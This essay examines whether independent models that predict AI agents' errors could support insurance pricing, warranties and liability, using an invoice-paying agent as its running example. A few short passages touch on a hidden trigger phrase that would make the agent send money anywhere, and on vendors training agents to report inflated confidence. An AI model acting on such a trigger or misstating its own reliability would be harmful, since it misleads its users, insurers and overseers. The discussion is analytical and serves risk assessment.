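# Could Independent Error-Prediction Models Underpin Insurance and Liability for Deployed AI?

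## What does it mean to insure an AI system on a prediction of its errors?

Companies have begun to let AI agents handle tasks that involve moving money. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that takes an instruction in ordinary language, plans the steps and carries them out with little or no human oversight. Suppose a company uses one to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order and sends the bank transfer. Most transfers are correct, but occasionally the agent pays an invoice twice, misreads a decimal point, or sends money to a fraudster's account listed on a forged invoice, and someone has to bear the cost.

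The company bears the cost unless a contract or an insurance policy shifts it. The firm that supplied the underlying model will usually owe little. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes standard business terms that cap OpenAI's liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Other model providers offer comparable terms. They do protect customers against intellectual-property claims, but that protection doesn't cover a misdirected payment. So the company may go to an insurer, which must set a price for covering an agent that is perhaps six months old and has almost no history of losses. A second model might fill that gap by estimating how often the agent will make mistakes, and on which invoices, so that the insurer can work from the estimate.

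### Error predictors and independence

An error predictor is a separate model that estimates how likely an AI system is to fail on a given task. Researchers usually call it an assessor. The idea goes back to *Training on the Test Set* (2022), by Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed. They objected that a test score of 97% is an average over many problems and doesn't show how the system will do on the next one. But a second model can learn from the record of which problems the system solved and which it failed. In their notation, the assessor estimates R̂(r | π, μ), the probability of result r when a system with profile π meets a situation μ. They proposed that every deployed AI system should come with an assessor.

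The estimate comes before the system acts. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) gives the example of an assessor that predicts how safely a self-driving car will complete a particular journey before it sets off. For the invoice agent, a predictor would use the features of a bill (a faint scan, an unfamiliar supplier, a change of bank details) to estimate the probability that the agent will mishandle it, without running the agent. Developers can tailor a predictor to one system or, as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes, design it to work across several.

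Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe an assessor as external and "ideally independent" in a technical sense. It is separate from the system and needs no access to the system's output, so an outside auditor could build one. Insurance also requires commercial independence, meaning that whoever builds and runs the error predictor neither sells the insured system nor gains from a particular score. A vendor could build a predictor that is technically separate from its system and still have a strong reason to want the predictor to forecast few errors.

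An insurer covering a year of payments mostly needs the failure rate for the whole deployment, rather than a prediction for one task. That rate is the average of the failure probabilities for the tasks that actually arrive. Suppose the agent mishandles 1 in 1,000 routine invoices and 1 in 10 of those that announce new bank details. If 1% of invoices announce new details, the agent gets about 0.2% of payments wrong. If that share rises to 5%, it gets about 0.6% wrong, even though the agent hasn't changed and the prediction for each task is still accurate. An insurer relying on last year's average would miss this increase, but could catch it by running a good predictor on this month's invoices.

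### Why not price from past claims?

Insurers ordinarily set premiums using records of past losses. A company that covers houses has decades of data on fires, from which its actuaries estimate frequency (how often losses occur per unit of use), severity (how much each loss costs) and exposure (how much use there is). They multiply these to get the expected loss. The insurer then adds a loading for expenses, profit and uncertainty to get the premium.

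Insurers have little loss data on AI agents, and what they have goes out of date. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, point out that the length of task a coding agent can finish unaided has been doubling roughly every four months, so loss tables will lag behind the systems they describe. They propose relying on performance evaluations, which test a particular system under the conditions it will meet in use. Like an actuarial table, these tests give a distribution over failures, but they derive it from simulation. They also distinguish systems that an industry-wide average would group together, since two agents built on the same model can fail at very different rates depending on their guardrails and prompts.

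The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which specialises in AI cover, and so has an interest in insurers believing this. But the Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, also finds too little loss history to estimate frequency or severity well, and calls simulation-based modelling a promising direction. Insurers have managed without a long record before. Trout and colleagues describe the pricing of nuclear power risk as remarkably accurate by the 1970s, despite very limited data. However, they estimate that the cycle of development, deployment and learning takes about fifty years for nuclear plants and about eight months for AI agents, so evidence about agents goes out of date quickly but can also be replaced quickly.

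The advantage of an error predictor over a test alone is that it uses the test results to estimate errors on invoices that nobody tested. These estimates are useful only if they carry over to new cases. Even then, they cover only how often errors occur, so the cost of a wrong payment has to be estimated separately.

### Underwriting, warranty and liability

Insurers, sellers and courts could each use such predictions, and they would ask different things of them.

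Underwriting is the insurer's decision about whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what terms. The insurer uses the prediction as an input to this private business judgement. The prediction can be wrong about any single invoice and still be useful, provided it is about right across all the insurer's customers.

A warranty is a seller's promise about performance. The agent's vendor might promise that no more than 1 payment in 500 will go wrong, and pay the customer if the measured rate is higher. An insurer often backs such a promise. Carrier Management (2025), a trade publication, reports that the firm Armilla has sold performance warranties on AI models since late 2023 with the backing of Swiss Re and others. The prediction helps the vendor choose an error rate it can afford to promise. Both sides then need a definition of "wrong payment" that gives them the same count, even in a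 dispute.

Liability is the legal question of who must pay an injured party. When Air Canada's customer-service chatbot invented a refund policy, a Canadian tribunal made the airline honour it, which CSIS says cost 812 Canadian dollars. A prediction could be used as evidence in such a dispute, although a court, unlike an underwriter, is concerned with one particular payment. A company that deployed an agent despite seeing a high predicted error rate would have to justify that decision, and a company that never checked the prediction might have to justify that too.

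Liability in this sense is separate from liability insurance, which pays what a policyholder legally owes to others. First-party cover instead pays for the policyholder's own losses. If the agent sends the company's money to a fraudster, that is a first-party loss. If the company is a bookkeeping firm and the money belonged to a client who then sues, the same mistake causes a liability loss.

### From a predicted error to money paid

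In all of these uses the prediction stands at the start of a chain: predicted error, actual error, harm, claim, money paid. For a single invoice, the insurer's expected payment is roughly

P(error) × P(harm, given an error) × P(claim, given harm) × average payment per claim,

where the average includes claims that end in no payment at all. An error predictor estimates only P(error), and any link in the chain can break.

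The predictor may be wrong about the agent, or the agent may err without doing harm because a clerk stops the transfer or an honest supplier returns the second payment. When there is harm, its size can vary widely. CSIS lists losses that it attributes to one failure mode, a system confidently generating false content, and they range from the chatbot's $812 to a $110 million defamation claim against Google. The list also includes two items that don't fit that description. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was over copyright, and the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to criminals using a deepfake, although no Arup system had made an error.

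Harm does not reliably lead to a claim, either. An underpaid supplier will complain within the week, but an overpaid one may keep quiet, and a company that never reconciles its accounts may never find out. Medicine has dealt with this problem for much longer. *National Practitioner Data Bank malpractice payment reports related to surgical never events*, a study of American malpractice payments from 1991 to 2025, describes the relation between injury, error and compensation as weak in both directions. Most patients injured by negligent care do not file claims, many claims that involve an error close without payment, and some claims are paid even though nobody identified an error. The claims that succeed tend to be easy to prove, such as those over an instrument left inside a patient. A misdirected bank transfer is somewhat similar because it leaves a record with a date and an amount. Bad advice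 from a chatbot usually leaves much vaguer evidence, so the invoice agent is a fairly easy test of this kind of insurance.

The insurer then has to agree that the policy applies. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that the same AI loss can count as a cyber incident, a technology error, a professional failure or a crime, each of which points to a different policy. A loss from a forged invoice that fools an AI agent could plausibly be any of the four. The company may have cover for one but not another, or its newer policy may exclude AI altogether.

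The prediction can still be useful. If the later links are similar across customers, ranking customers by predicted error also ranks them by expected cost, and the insurer can learn the remaining factors from claims as they come in. If the links differ, the ranking can be misleading, because a company with a mediocre agent and a vigilant accounts department may well be a better risk than one with a better agent and a less careful accounts department.

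### Adverse selection and moral hazard

Those differences between customers matter more because the customers know about them and the insurer often does not. If the insurer charges every company with an invoice agent the same premium, companies with careful controls will work out that they are overpaying and go without cover, while those with sloppy controls will see a bargain. The insurer's losses then rise, it raises the premium, and more of the careful companies leave. In this process, called adverse selection, riskier customers buy more cover because the insurer cannot tell them from safer ones. The theory, which George Akerlof, Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz worked out in the 1970s, predicts that cover will shrink or disappear where sellers cannot verify what buyers know.

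Some evidence suggests that the hidden differences between AI systems are large. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from leading models of similar capability and age. The results varied dramatically, apparently because the developers had built in different safeguards. There is weaker evidence that riskier firms are already keener to buy cover. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, summarise a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, in which heavy users of generative AI and firms that had already suffered serious incidents showed more interest in cover. They say this hints at adverse selection, but it is only a hint, because heavy users have more to insure and an insurer who asks about usage can charge them for it. Adverse selection arises from risks the insurer cannot observe, and an independent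 error predictor might reveal some of them.

Moral hazard arises after the sale, when the customer takes less care because someone else will bear the loss. Once insured, our company might remove the clerk who approves every payment above 10,000 dollars. The agent's error rate and any prediction of it would stay the same, but more of its errors would turn into losses. A predictor that evaluates only the agent therefore cannot replace insurers' older remedies, such as deductibles, which make the customer pay the first part of each loss, and policy terms that require audits or human checks.

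### Berliner's criteria

Insurers have a standard checklist of nine criteria for deciding whether a kind of risk is insurable. Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set it out in 1982. The Geneva Association applied the criteria to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and marked each one red for a violation of insurability under traditional insurance models, yellow for some challenges, or green for minimal ones.

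| Criterion | What an insurer hopes for | The Geneva Association on generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of loss | Losses occur by chance, in a pattern someone can estimate | Hard to judge where nobody systematically validates the output |
| Maximum possible loss | The worst event stays within what the insurer can pay | **Red.** Faulty or malicious code could cause massive disruption |
| Average loss | A typical claim of moderate size | **Red.** Misinformation or regulatory fines can be costly |
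| Loss frequency | Enough losses to learn from | Little data so far; enough losses likely in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | The insurer knows roughly what the customer knows | **Red.** Insurers struggle to verify systems and controls |
| Adequate premiums | A price that covers losses and that customers can afford | Extra loading for uncertainty may be too much for small firms |
| Acceptable limits | Cover high enough to be worth buying | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
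| Public policy | Cover that fits social values | Harmful or biased content raises ethical objections |
| Legal permissibility | Cover that complies with settled law | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

CSIS has brought this verdict to a wider audience, but its report states it inconsistently. The body of the report rates three criteria red (the same three as in the table), five yellow and one green. The list of key judgments near the front replaces average loss with loss frequency among the failures and describes the other six criteria as at risk. The original supports the version in the body. Jia and colleagues single out maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry, and the Geneva Association's comments on frequency are comparatively mild.

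The colour ratings are only a rough guide. The Geneva Association calls the exercise inherently subjective and invites insurers to challenge it. It also rates generative AI as a single category, while finding that older AI built for one defined task fits the criteria relatively well. An invoice agent falls somewhere between the two, because it uses a general-purpose model for a narrow job whose failures people can count.

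An error predictor would help most with information asymmetry, and somewhat with estimating how often losses occur. It would not help estimate the size of an average loss or of the largest one. CSIS regards information asymmetry as the most fundamental of the failures and expects fixing it to make all the others easier to repair. That seems right for premiums and limits, which insurers set cautiously because they cannot see what they are covering. It is less convincing for the maximum possible loss, where much of the worry is that thousands of customers run the same few models. Even an insurer that knew every agent's error rate exactly could still receive a thousand claims at once.

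## How does one model learn to predict another's errors, and how well does it do?

An error predictor learns from a record of a system's successes and failures, much as a credit score comes from a record of repaid and unpaid loans. To build one for the invoice agent, a developer would run the agent on several thousand old invoices whose correct treatment is already known and mark each result right or wrong. The developer would also record features of each invoice, such as the quality of the scan, the number of lines and whether the supplier is new, and train a second model to use them to estimate the probability that the agent will get a new invoice wrong. To test the second model, the developer would compare its estimates with the agent's results on invoices left out of the training.

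The second model estimates the probability of each possible result for a given system and task, a quantity Hernández-Orallo and colleagues defined. If the only possible results are right and wrong, it needs to estimate just one number, since the probability of error is 1 minus the probability of success. Each row of training data holds a description of the task, a description of the system and the score. A predictor needs the system description only if it covers more than one system. Covering many systems also gives it far more training data, which matters to an insurer whose customers each have a short record.

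Researchers had tried most of these ideas by 2024, some as part of a programme called "Predictable AI", which prioritises anticipating a system's results over improving its performance. In the early work reviewed by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, small language models could predict the successes of larger ones on certain tasks, and predictors trained on more than 100 tasks from the BIG-bench benchmark did better than the systems' own statements of confidence. These predictors tended to do badly on unfamiliar kinds of task, and much of the later research has looked for features that carry over to new tasks.

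### Describing tasks by what they demand

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* offers the most developed answer. Its researchers gave 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks to 15 language models, the best of which was OpenAI's o1, now rather old. GPT-4o, itself one of the 15, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the answers against the known solutions. When the researchers checked 100 of the gradings by hand, 98 were right. They had already removed about 16% of the original questions as inaccurate, subjective or ambiguous, and they dropped another 12% or so because the two graders did not clearly agree. An insurer can't leave out ambiguous invoices, which are probably where many of the errors and most of the disputes would be.

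The researchers then had a language model use written rubrics to rate each question on 18 scales, running from 0 to "5 or above", for the abilities and knowledge it demands. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Other scales record how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. Ten easy sums marked as one question give ten chances to make a mistake, and a forty-line invoice is harder than a two-line one for the same reason. A nineteenth feature records how hard it is to guess the answer. None of these measures is specific to a benchmark, so in principle they could describe both exam questions and invoices.

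For each of the 15 models, the researchers trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts questions by a series of simple tests, such as whether the demand for logical reasoning is above 3. Training took about four seconds on a laptop processor. For comparison, they trained another forest on word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, and they fine-tuned a small language model to predict success directly from the text of the question. Fine-tuning took about 300 hours on a graphics processor.

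The scales can also explain a forecast. A model's ability on each scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a model has an ability of 2 on some scale and a task demands 4, the model will probably fail, and an underwriter can see why. That explanation is more useful than a probability alone when an insurer decides which tasks to exclude from a policy or where to require a human check.

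### Ranking tasks and getting the probabilities right

A predictor can be good in two different ways. Discrimination is its ability to rank failures above successes. AUROC, the usual measure, is the probability that a randomly chosen failure received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen success. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match actual failure rates. Researchers often measure it by expected calibration error (ECE). They group similar predictions, then average the gaps between the mean prediction and the actual failure rate in each group, giving larger groups more weight.

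Suppose a rather careless agent handles 1,000 invoices and gets 17 of them wrong. Three predictors have given their probabilities of error in advance:

| Kind of invoice | Number | Actual errors | Predictor A | Predictor B | Predictor C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 9 (1%) | 1% | 5% | 1.7% |
| Poor scan | 80 | 4 (5%) | 5% | 20% | 1.7% |
| New bank details | 20 | 4 (20%) | 20% | 50% | 1.7% |
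| **Total errors** | 1,000 | 17 | 17 forecast | 71 forecast | 17 forecast |
| **AUROC** | | | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| **ECE** | | | 0 | 0.054 | 0 |

Predictors A and B rank the invoices in the same order, so they have the same AUROC. But if each error costs the insurer $1,000, Predictor A implies expected losses of $17,000 and Predictor B implies $71,000. An insurer that relied on B would charge about four times too much and lose its customers. If B had underestimated losses by as much, the insurer would have attracted many customers but lost money on them. Predictor C gets the total right by giving every invoice the same probability, but it can't distinguish a company that pays the same suppliers every month from one that is always adding new ones. An insurer needs calibration to set its overall price level and discrimination to share the cost fairly among customers.

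The table also shows that an ECE that looks small can be large relative to the actual error rate, which is a weakness of the measure. Predictor B's score of 0.054 means that its probabilities are off by 5.4 percentage points on average, more than three times the actual error rate of 1.7%.

In the results of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, two predictors tie on ranking and differ on probabilities. These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

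| Where the test questions came from | Demand scales: AUROC / ECE | Word embeddings: AUROC / ECE | Fine-tuned language model: AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks seen in training | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.840 / 0.043 |
| New tasks | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.788 / 0.075 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 / 0.037 | 0.480 / 0.114 | 0.692 / 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, the random forest that used demand scales ranked questions as well as the fine-tuned language model did, with about a quarter of the calibration error. Its performance also dropped less on unfamiliar material, where the random forest that used word embeddings did slightly worse than chance.

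An ECE of 0.011 is impressive for models that got between 16% and 90% of the questions wrong, but would be much less so for an invoice agent that gets 0.2% of payments wrong. A forecast one percentage point too high would put that agent's error rate at 1.2%, six times the true rate.

Poor calibration is often easier to fix than poor ranking. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor on language models' answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and tested it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. It ranked the trivia answers as well as a predictor trained on trivia (AUROC 0.896 against 0.895), but its ECE was 0.105, against 0.023 for the other predictor. The researchers then used 5% of the trivia data to learn a correction from the predicted probabilities to the actual success rates. This lowered the ECE to 0.031 and left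 the ranking unchanged. An insurer might similarly buy or build a predictor trained on other companies' agents, then check a few hundred of a new customer's payments to correct the predicted probabilities. The insurer would still have to find out which of those payments were wrong, and if errors are rare, a few hundred payments may not contain any.

### Choosing what to train for

The penalty used to train a predictor affects whether its outputs are probabilities at all. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of mishandling a particular invoice. Under squared error, the penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for none). A forecast of 20% then has an expected penalty of 0.16, lower than any other forecast (0% gives 0.20 and 50% gives 0.25). Statisticians call a rule strictly proper when forecasting the true probability always has a lower expected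 penalty than any other forecast. Under absolute error, which uses the gap itself, a forecast of 20% has an expected penalty of 0.32 and a forecast of 0% has only 0.20, so a predictor trained this way would learn to forecast 0%.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested error predictors on twenty prediction problems with tabular data and found that training a predictor on the measure the developer ultimately cares about often did not give the best results. For systems that predict quantities, such as a household's energy use, they forecast the squared error better by training on a logistic loss, which flattens out large errors, and then converting the result. Adding information about the direction of the error did not generally help. They suggest that the largest errors in such data are mostly flukes that no predictor could foresee, so trying to fit them makes the predictor worse.

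That lesson works for forecasting typical errors, but insurers should be careful with it. In insurance, a few very large losses may account for much of the cost, and a training target that gives them less weight could hide them. This is another reason to keep the cost of an error out of the predictor's training target.

Rewarding a model for good confidence statements may matter more than which rule sets the reward. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small language model to state its confidence while working through a simulated shopping task. Six reward rules gave AUROCs between 0.820 and 0.882, too close to separate statistically, while training without any such reward gave 0.559. One of the six, absolute error, did about as well as the others, but AUROC measures only ranking, so it can't show whether that rule distorted the stated probabilities.

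### Predicting the failures of agents

The results so far mostly concern single answers to questions. An agent works through many steps, so its failures could be harder to predict. Research on predicting agent failures has grown quickly in 2026. Most of it studies coding agents, because public leaderboards record which agent solved which task.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, adapted a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each test-taker an ability and each problem a difficulty, and derives the chance of success from the gap between them. They split an agent's ability between its language model (m) and its scaffold (s), the prompts, tools and other software around the model:

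P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θₘ + θₛ − β)),

where θₘ and θₛ are the two abilities and β is the difficulty of the task. When the combined ability equals the difficulty, the agent has a 50% chance. When it is 2 points higher the chance is 88%, and at 4 points it is 98%. To forecast results on a task that no agent has tried, the researchers estimate its difficulty from features such as the problem statement and the state of the code.

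On new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, this gave an AUROC of 0.841. But the features included the reference solution and the grading tests, and an insurer wouldn't have the right answer in advance. When Ge and colleagues used only the problem statement, the best AUROC was 0.786. A rule that ignored the task and used only each agent's average success rate scored 0.718, so knowing which agents were good accounted for much of the apparent skill.

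Splitting ability into model and scaffold is probably the more useful part for insurance, because companies assemble agents from common parts and an insurer will keep meeting untested combinations. For new combinations of familiar models and scaffolds, the method scored 0.930, compared with 0.852 for a rule based only on how often other agents had solved each task. It also made testing cheaper. A full run on SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars, and the forecast gave a starting estimate of a new agent's ability as accurate as one from about ten randomly chosen test tasks. The method can't handle an entirely new model or scaffold. It also assumes that the two abilities add up, which may stop being true as developers train models alongside their own scaffolds.

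A predictor's overall score doesn't necessarily show how well it distinguishes hard tasks from easy ones. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) studied 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks and 497 agents. They found that a predictor could score 0.715 while giving every task the same difficulty, because a randomly chosen success is more likely to have come from a strong agent. When they instead measured how well their predictors ranked tasks by difficulty within a benchmark, the best correlation was 0.399 (1 would be a perfect ranking), and it fell to 0.225 on benchmarks left out of training.

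This matters less to an underwriter than to a benchmark designer, because an underwriter also wants to tell strong agents from weak ones. But an ordinary test average can do that without an error predictor. The predictor is useful for identifying which tasks are hard, so that the insurer can adjust for each customer's mix of work, but it has shown only modest skill at this so far.

Some of this research uses features that a language model scores, and those scores can change between runs. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) avoids this problem by using only fixed, measurable properties of the code and the text, and still finds that agents' success is predictable. In a dispute over a premium, it would help if the insurer and the customer could both run the predictor and get the same number.

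### Hard tasks and unlucky attempts

An agent can try the same task twice and succeed only once. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, asked whether predictors can tell which attempt will fail, or only which task is hard. In their example, an agent tried two software tasks ten times each and solved the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that assigns a 10% risk of failure to the first task and a 90% risk to the second has an AUROC of 0.900 over all twenty attempts. Within either task, it is no better than chance because it gives every attempt the same score.

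Published predictors of agent failure have reported AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94, but most of that performance apparently comes from recognising hard tasks. In the large datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, more than 99.93% of the comparisons behind the AUROC were between attempts at different tasks or by different models. When they compared only attempts by the same model at the same task, predictors given the first few steps had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.55. Predictions improved later in a run, at least for weaker models.

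In the study's calculations, stopping runs early would save computing resources only if the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. The threshold for payments could be lower, since preventing a misdirected transfer is worth more than saving computing time. But a monitor that does little better than chance won't do much to stop a failing agent in time.

It is much less of a problem for pricing, which depends on how often attempts at each kind of task fail, not on which ones fail. In one dataset, a predictor given only the results of an agent's other attempts at the same task had a Brier score of 0.103 (the average squared error of its probabilities, so lower is better). Adding a full record of the current attempt did not change the score. For an agent that does similar work every day, a record of past results may therefore be enough for pricing.

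Failures were also harder to predict for stronger models. Across 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest. The researchers treat this as an association, since the models differ in other ways. If the pattern holds, the remaining failures of good agents will look increasingly random. Insurance is well suited to such losses if someone can estimate their rate.

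Perhaps an agent can predict its own success better than an outside observer can. Hathidara trained an agent to state, at every step of a simulated household task, how likely it was to eventually succeed. Its ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, but the improvement again came mainly from recognising hard tasks, and the agent still had trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one. An insurer would also have reason to hesitate because the signal comes from the insured system, and the vendor could use the same kind of training that makes an agent report its confidence honestly to make it sound confident.

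### Does a predictor need to see inside the system?

A black-box predictor works only from a system's inputs and outputs. Insurers would usually have to use one, because the companies that sell the leading models don't share their weights. If the best evidence about errors were in a system's internal workings, an independent predictor would be at a disadvantage.

Xiao and colleagues tested a version of this worry by training two large language models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict whether their own and each other's answers on the MMLU exam were correct. When the models could see the answers, Qwen did better than Llama even at predicting Llama's successes, apparently because it knew more about the subjects. When the researchers hid the answers to remove that advantage, the two were about equally accurate (78.2% for Qwen and 77.6% for Llama). The researchers conclude that a model has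 little special knowledge of its own correctness.

Those last two figures are weaker evidence than they look. Llama answers about 78% of the exam questions correctly, so a rule that always predicted a correct answer would also be right about 78% of the time. The two predictors may have tied because neither learned much from the questions alone.

Xiao and colleagues report stronger evidence from a fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, which they trained on the graded answers of eight different models. This general predictor forecast Qwen3-8B's own correctness better than a copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on its own record (AUROC 0.867 against 0.835). It also judged Llama3-70B's answers far better than Llama3-70B did without training (0.849 against 0.584). On average it beat predictors specialised in a single model, even with the same amount of training data. This is encouraging for insurers because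 an outsider with records from many systems could know more about a system's errors than a vendor with records from only one.

These stronger results come from predictors that could see the answer, and even its wording gave useful clues. They show how well an outsider can check work after it is done, for instance when deciding whether a payment was wrong. A forecast made before the agent acts has less information to use.

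The main evidence for using a model's internal workings to predict its errors comes from Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*. They trained random forests on activations, the numbers a network computes on its way to an answer, from six small language models. From the activations at the first word or word fragment of an answer, the forests predicted whether the whole answer would be correct with about 75% accuracy. For Llama 2 13B, their accuracy on trivia questions was 78%, while asking the model how confident it was gave 60%, hardly better than always predicting the more common result (59%). For Llama 3 8B, though, asking the model gave 79% and the activations gave 78%.

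So internal signals sometimes work better than prompting, which is the comparison Liu and colleagues made. An insurer would want to know how they compare with a trained outside predictor. The results of Xiao and colleagues don't settle this, because they tested whether a model judges itself better than another model does. The model's activations while it is answering might still contain information that neither judge can use.

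Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues made a more direct comparison for agents. They trained linear classifiers on the internal states of two open models during coding tasks. Within the same task, the average AUROC was about 0.51 for both models, where 0.5 is chance. For one model, they also built a black-box predictor from three measures of how long the run had been so far. Over the whole dataset, it ranked failures better than the best internal-state classifier. They used only linear classifiers, so a more elaborate method might find something these missed. Still, on this evidence, an insurer without access to an agent's internal states loses little accuracy in forecasting ordinary failures.

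The strongest argument for inside access concerns failures that don't appear in a predictor's training record. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors with access to a system's weights can find problems that they would miss by only querying it, because they can mount stronger attacks, study its internal workings and fine-tune it to bring out hidden behaviour. An error predictor, by contrast, extrapolates from errors it has already seen. If a certain hidden phrase in a document would make the invoice agent send money anywhere, and no test invoice ever contained that phrase, a black-box predictor will rate the agent as safe. A predictor that reads activations could make the same mistake if it learned from the same invoices. An insurer could reasonably price everyday payment errors without inside access and still ask for a deeper audit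 before offering a high limit.

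## Do the predictions hold for new models, new conditions and rare failures?

An insurance policy commonly runs for a year, and an invoice agent or its work can change several times during that year. The vendor might move to a newer language model, an engineer might rewrite the prompt, or the company might buy a competitor and take on 2,000 unfamiliar suppliers. The error predictor still reflects the record it learned from. Researchers call it distribution shift when tasks, users or conditions change so much that past results become a poor guide. An insurer has to distinguish between changes in the tasks, in the system and in what counts as an error, because each harms the predictions in a different way and needs a different fix.

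### What can change during a policy

A predictor can handle a change in the mix of familiar tasks, such as a rise in invoices with new bank details. It is harder to predict errors on kinds of invoices missing from the record. Suppose the agent has only handled invoices in English and the company opens an office in Hanoi. The predictor will still produce a probability for each Vietnamese invoice, based on the English ones it most resembles, and an underwriter can't tell from the number that it is little more than a guess.

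A change in the system can make the predictions unreliable, even for kinds of invoices the company has processed for years. Such a change is easy to miss because a model can behave differently under the same name. Many companies use a model through an endpoint, a copy that a hosting firm runs for them. *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared the test scores of 103 endpoints serving six open-weight models with those of the firm's own reference copies, set up as the models' developers recommend. Most endpoints matched the reference, but 24 scored significantly below it. Two hosts of GLM-5.3 Flash cut off its output at about 32,000 tokens (word fragments) and scored 22.3% and 28.5% on a science test, against 55.4% for the reference. Two hosts of another model returned booking IDs and similar text as numbers. An invoice agent with that fault might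 drop the leading zero from an account number.

Leading models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering, and customers can lower it to save money. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on its general index at low effort, at $0.98 per task, and 58 at maximum effort, at $10.04 per task. If a customer lowers the setting after the insurer has priced the policy, the agent in use is no longer the one the insurer priced.

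The definition of an error can change while the tasks and the system stay the same. The company's auditors might decide, for example, that paying a supplier three weeks early is a mistake. Test makers revise their definitions too. Artificial Analysis corrected the answer keys for two questions in its long-document test, replaced the language model that marks the answers, and warned that the old and new raw scores are not directly comparable. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the graders behind its main index, and scores rose slightly although the tested models were the same. A predictor trained under an old definition may still accurately predict errors under that definition, even though nobody uses it any more. This kind of change is the easiest to repair if someone kept the agent's old outputs, because a person can mark them again under the new definition without rerunning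 the agent.

### Moving a predictor to a new model

If a vendor replaces the model inside its agent, the insurer could run the new version on thousands of invoices and train a new predictor from scratch. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, tested an approach that needs fewer runs of the new model. They trained one predictor on the records of many older models, then gave it the new model's results on about 100 reference questions. Using more reference questions hardly helped.

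Each row of training data described a question and listed which reference questions a given model had answered correctly. The best descriptions usually used embeddings to measure how similar the question was to each reference question. This makes sense because a new model that fails the reference questions most similar to a given question will probably fail that question too.

They ran the experiment on two collections. One held 4,285 questions from HELM-Lite, a general benchmark, with results for 30 models from various companies. The other, which they assembled, held 37,529 reasoning questions from 22 datasets, with results for 14 OpenAI models. They deliberately made the transfer hard. On HELM-Lite, they trained the predictor on results from 18 models and tested it on eight from Anthropic and Meta, companies absent from its training data. On the reasoning questions, they trained it on results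 from eight older OpenAI models and tested it on four versions of GPT-4.

The approach worked well on familiar kinds of question. A predictor trained only on thousands of the new model's own results always ranked questions better than the shared predictor, but the gap was generally small. The shared predictor almost always matched or beat two simpler methods, one that used only the 100 reference results and one that used only the older models' records. Choosing the reference questions at random worked about as well as choosing them by elaborate statistical methods, which makes it easier for an insurer to replace them regularly so that vendors can't train on them.

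Pacchiardi and colleagues then held out whole kinds of question, such as arithmetic, causal reasoning or law, and trained the predictors on the rest. The predictors generally did worse. They kept some skill in a few of the seven trials, including the one on arithmetic, but in others even the predictor with the new model's full record did poorly. In four of the seven, at least one of the simpler methods beat the shared predictor, probably because the shared predictor had overfitted to the kinds of question it trained on. New kinds of question were therefore a harder problem than new models, which had been fairly manageable.

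The researchers concluded that language models are inherently hard to predict, but allowed that better descriptions of the questions might help. Later work gives some support to the idea that better descriptions help. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, demand ratings kept some ranking ability on new benchmarks where embeddings had none. But their probabilities were less well calibrated on those benchmarks, and an insurer entering a new line of business would be relying on these weaker probabilities.

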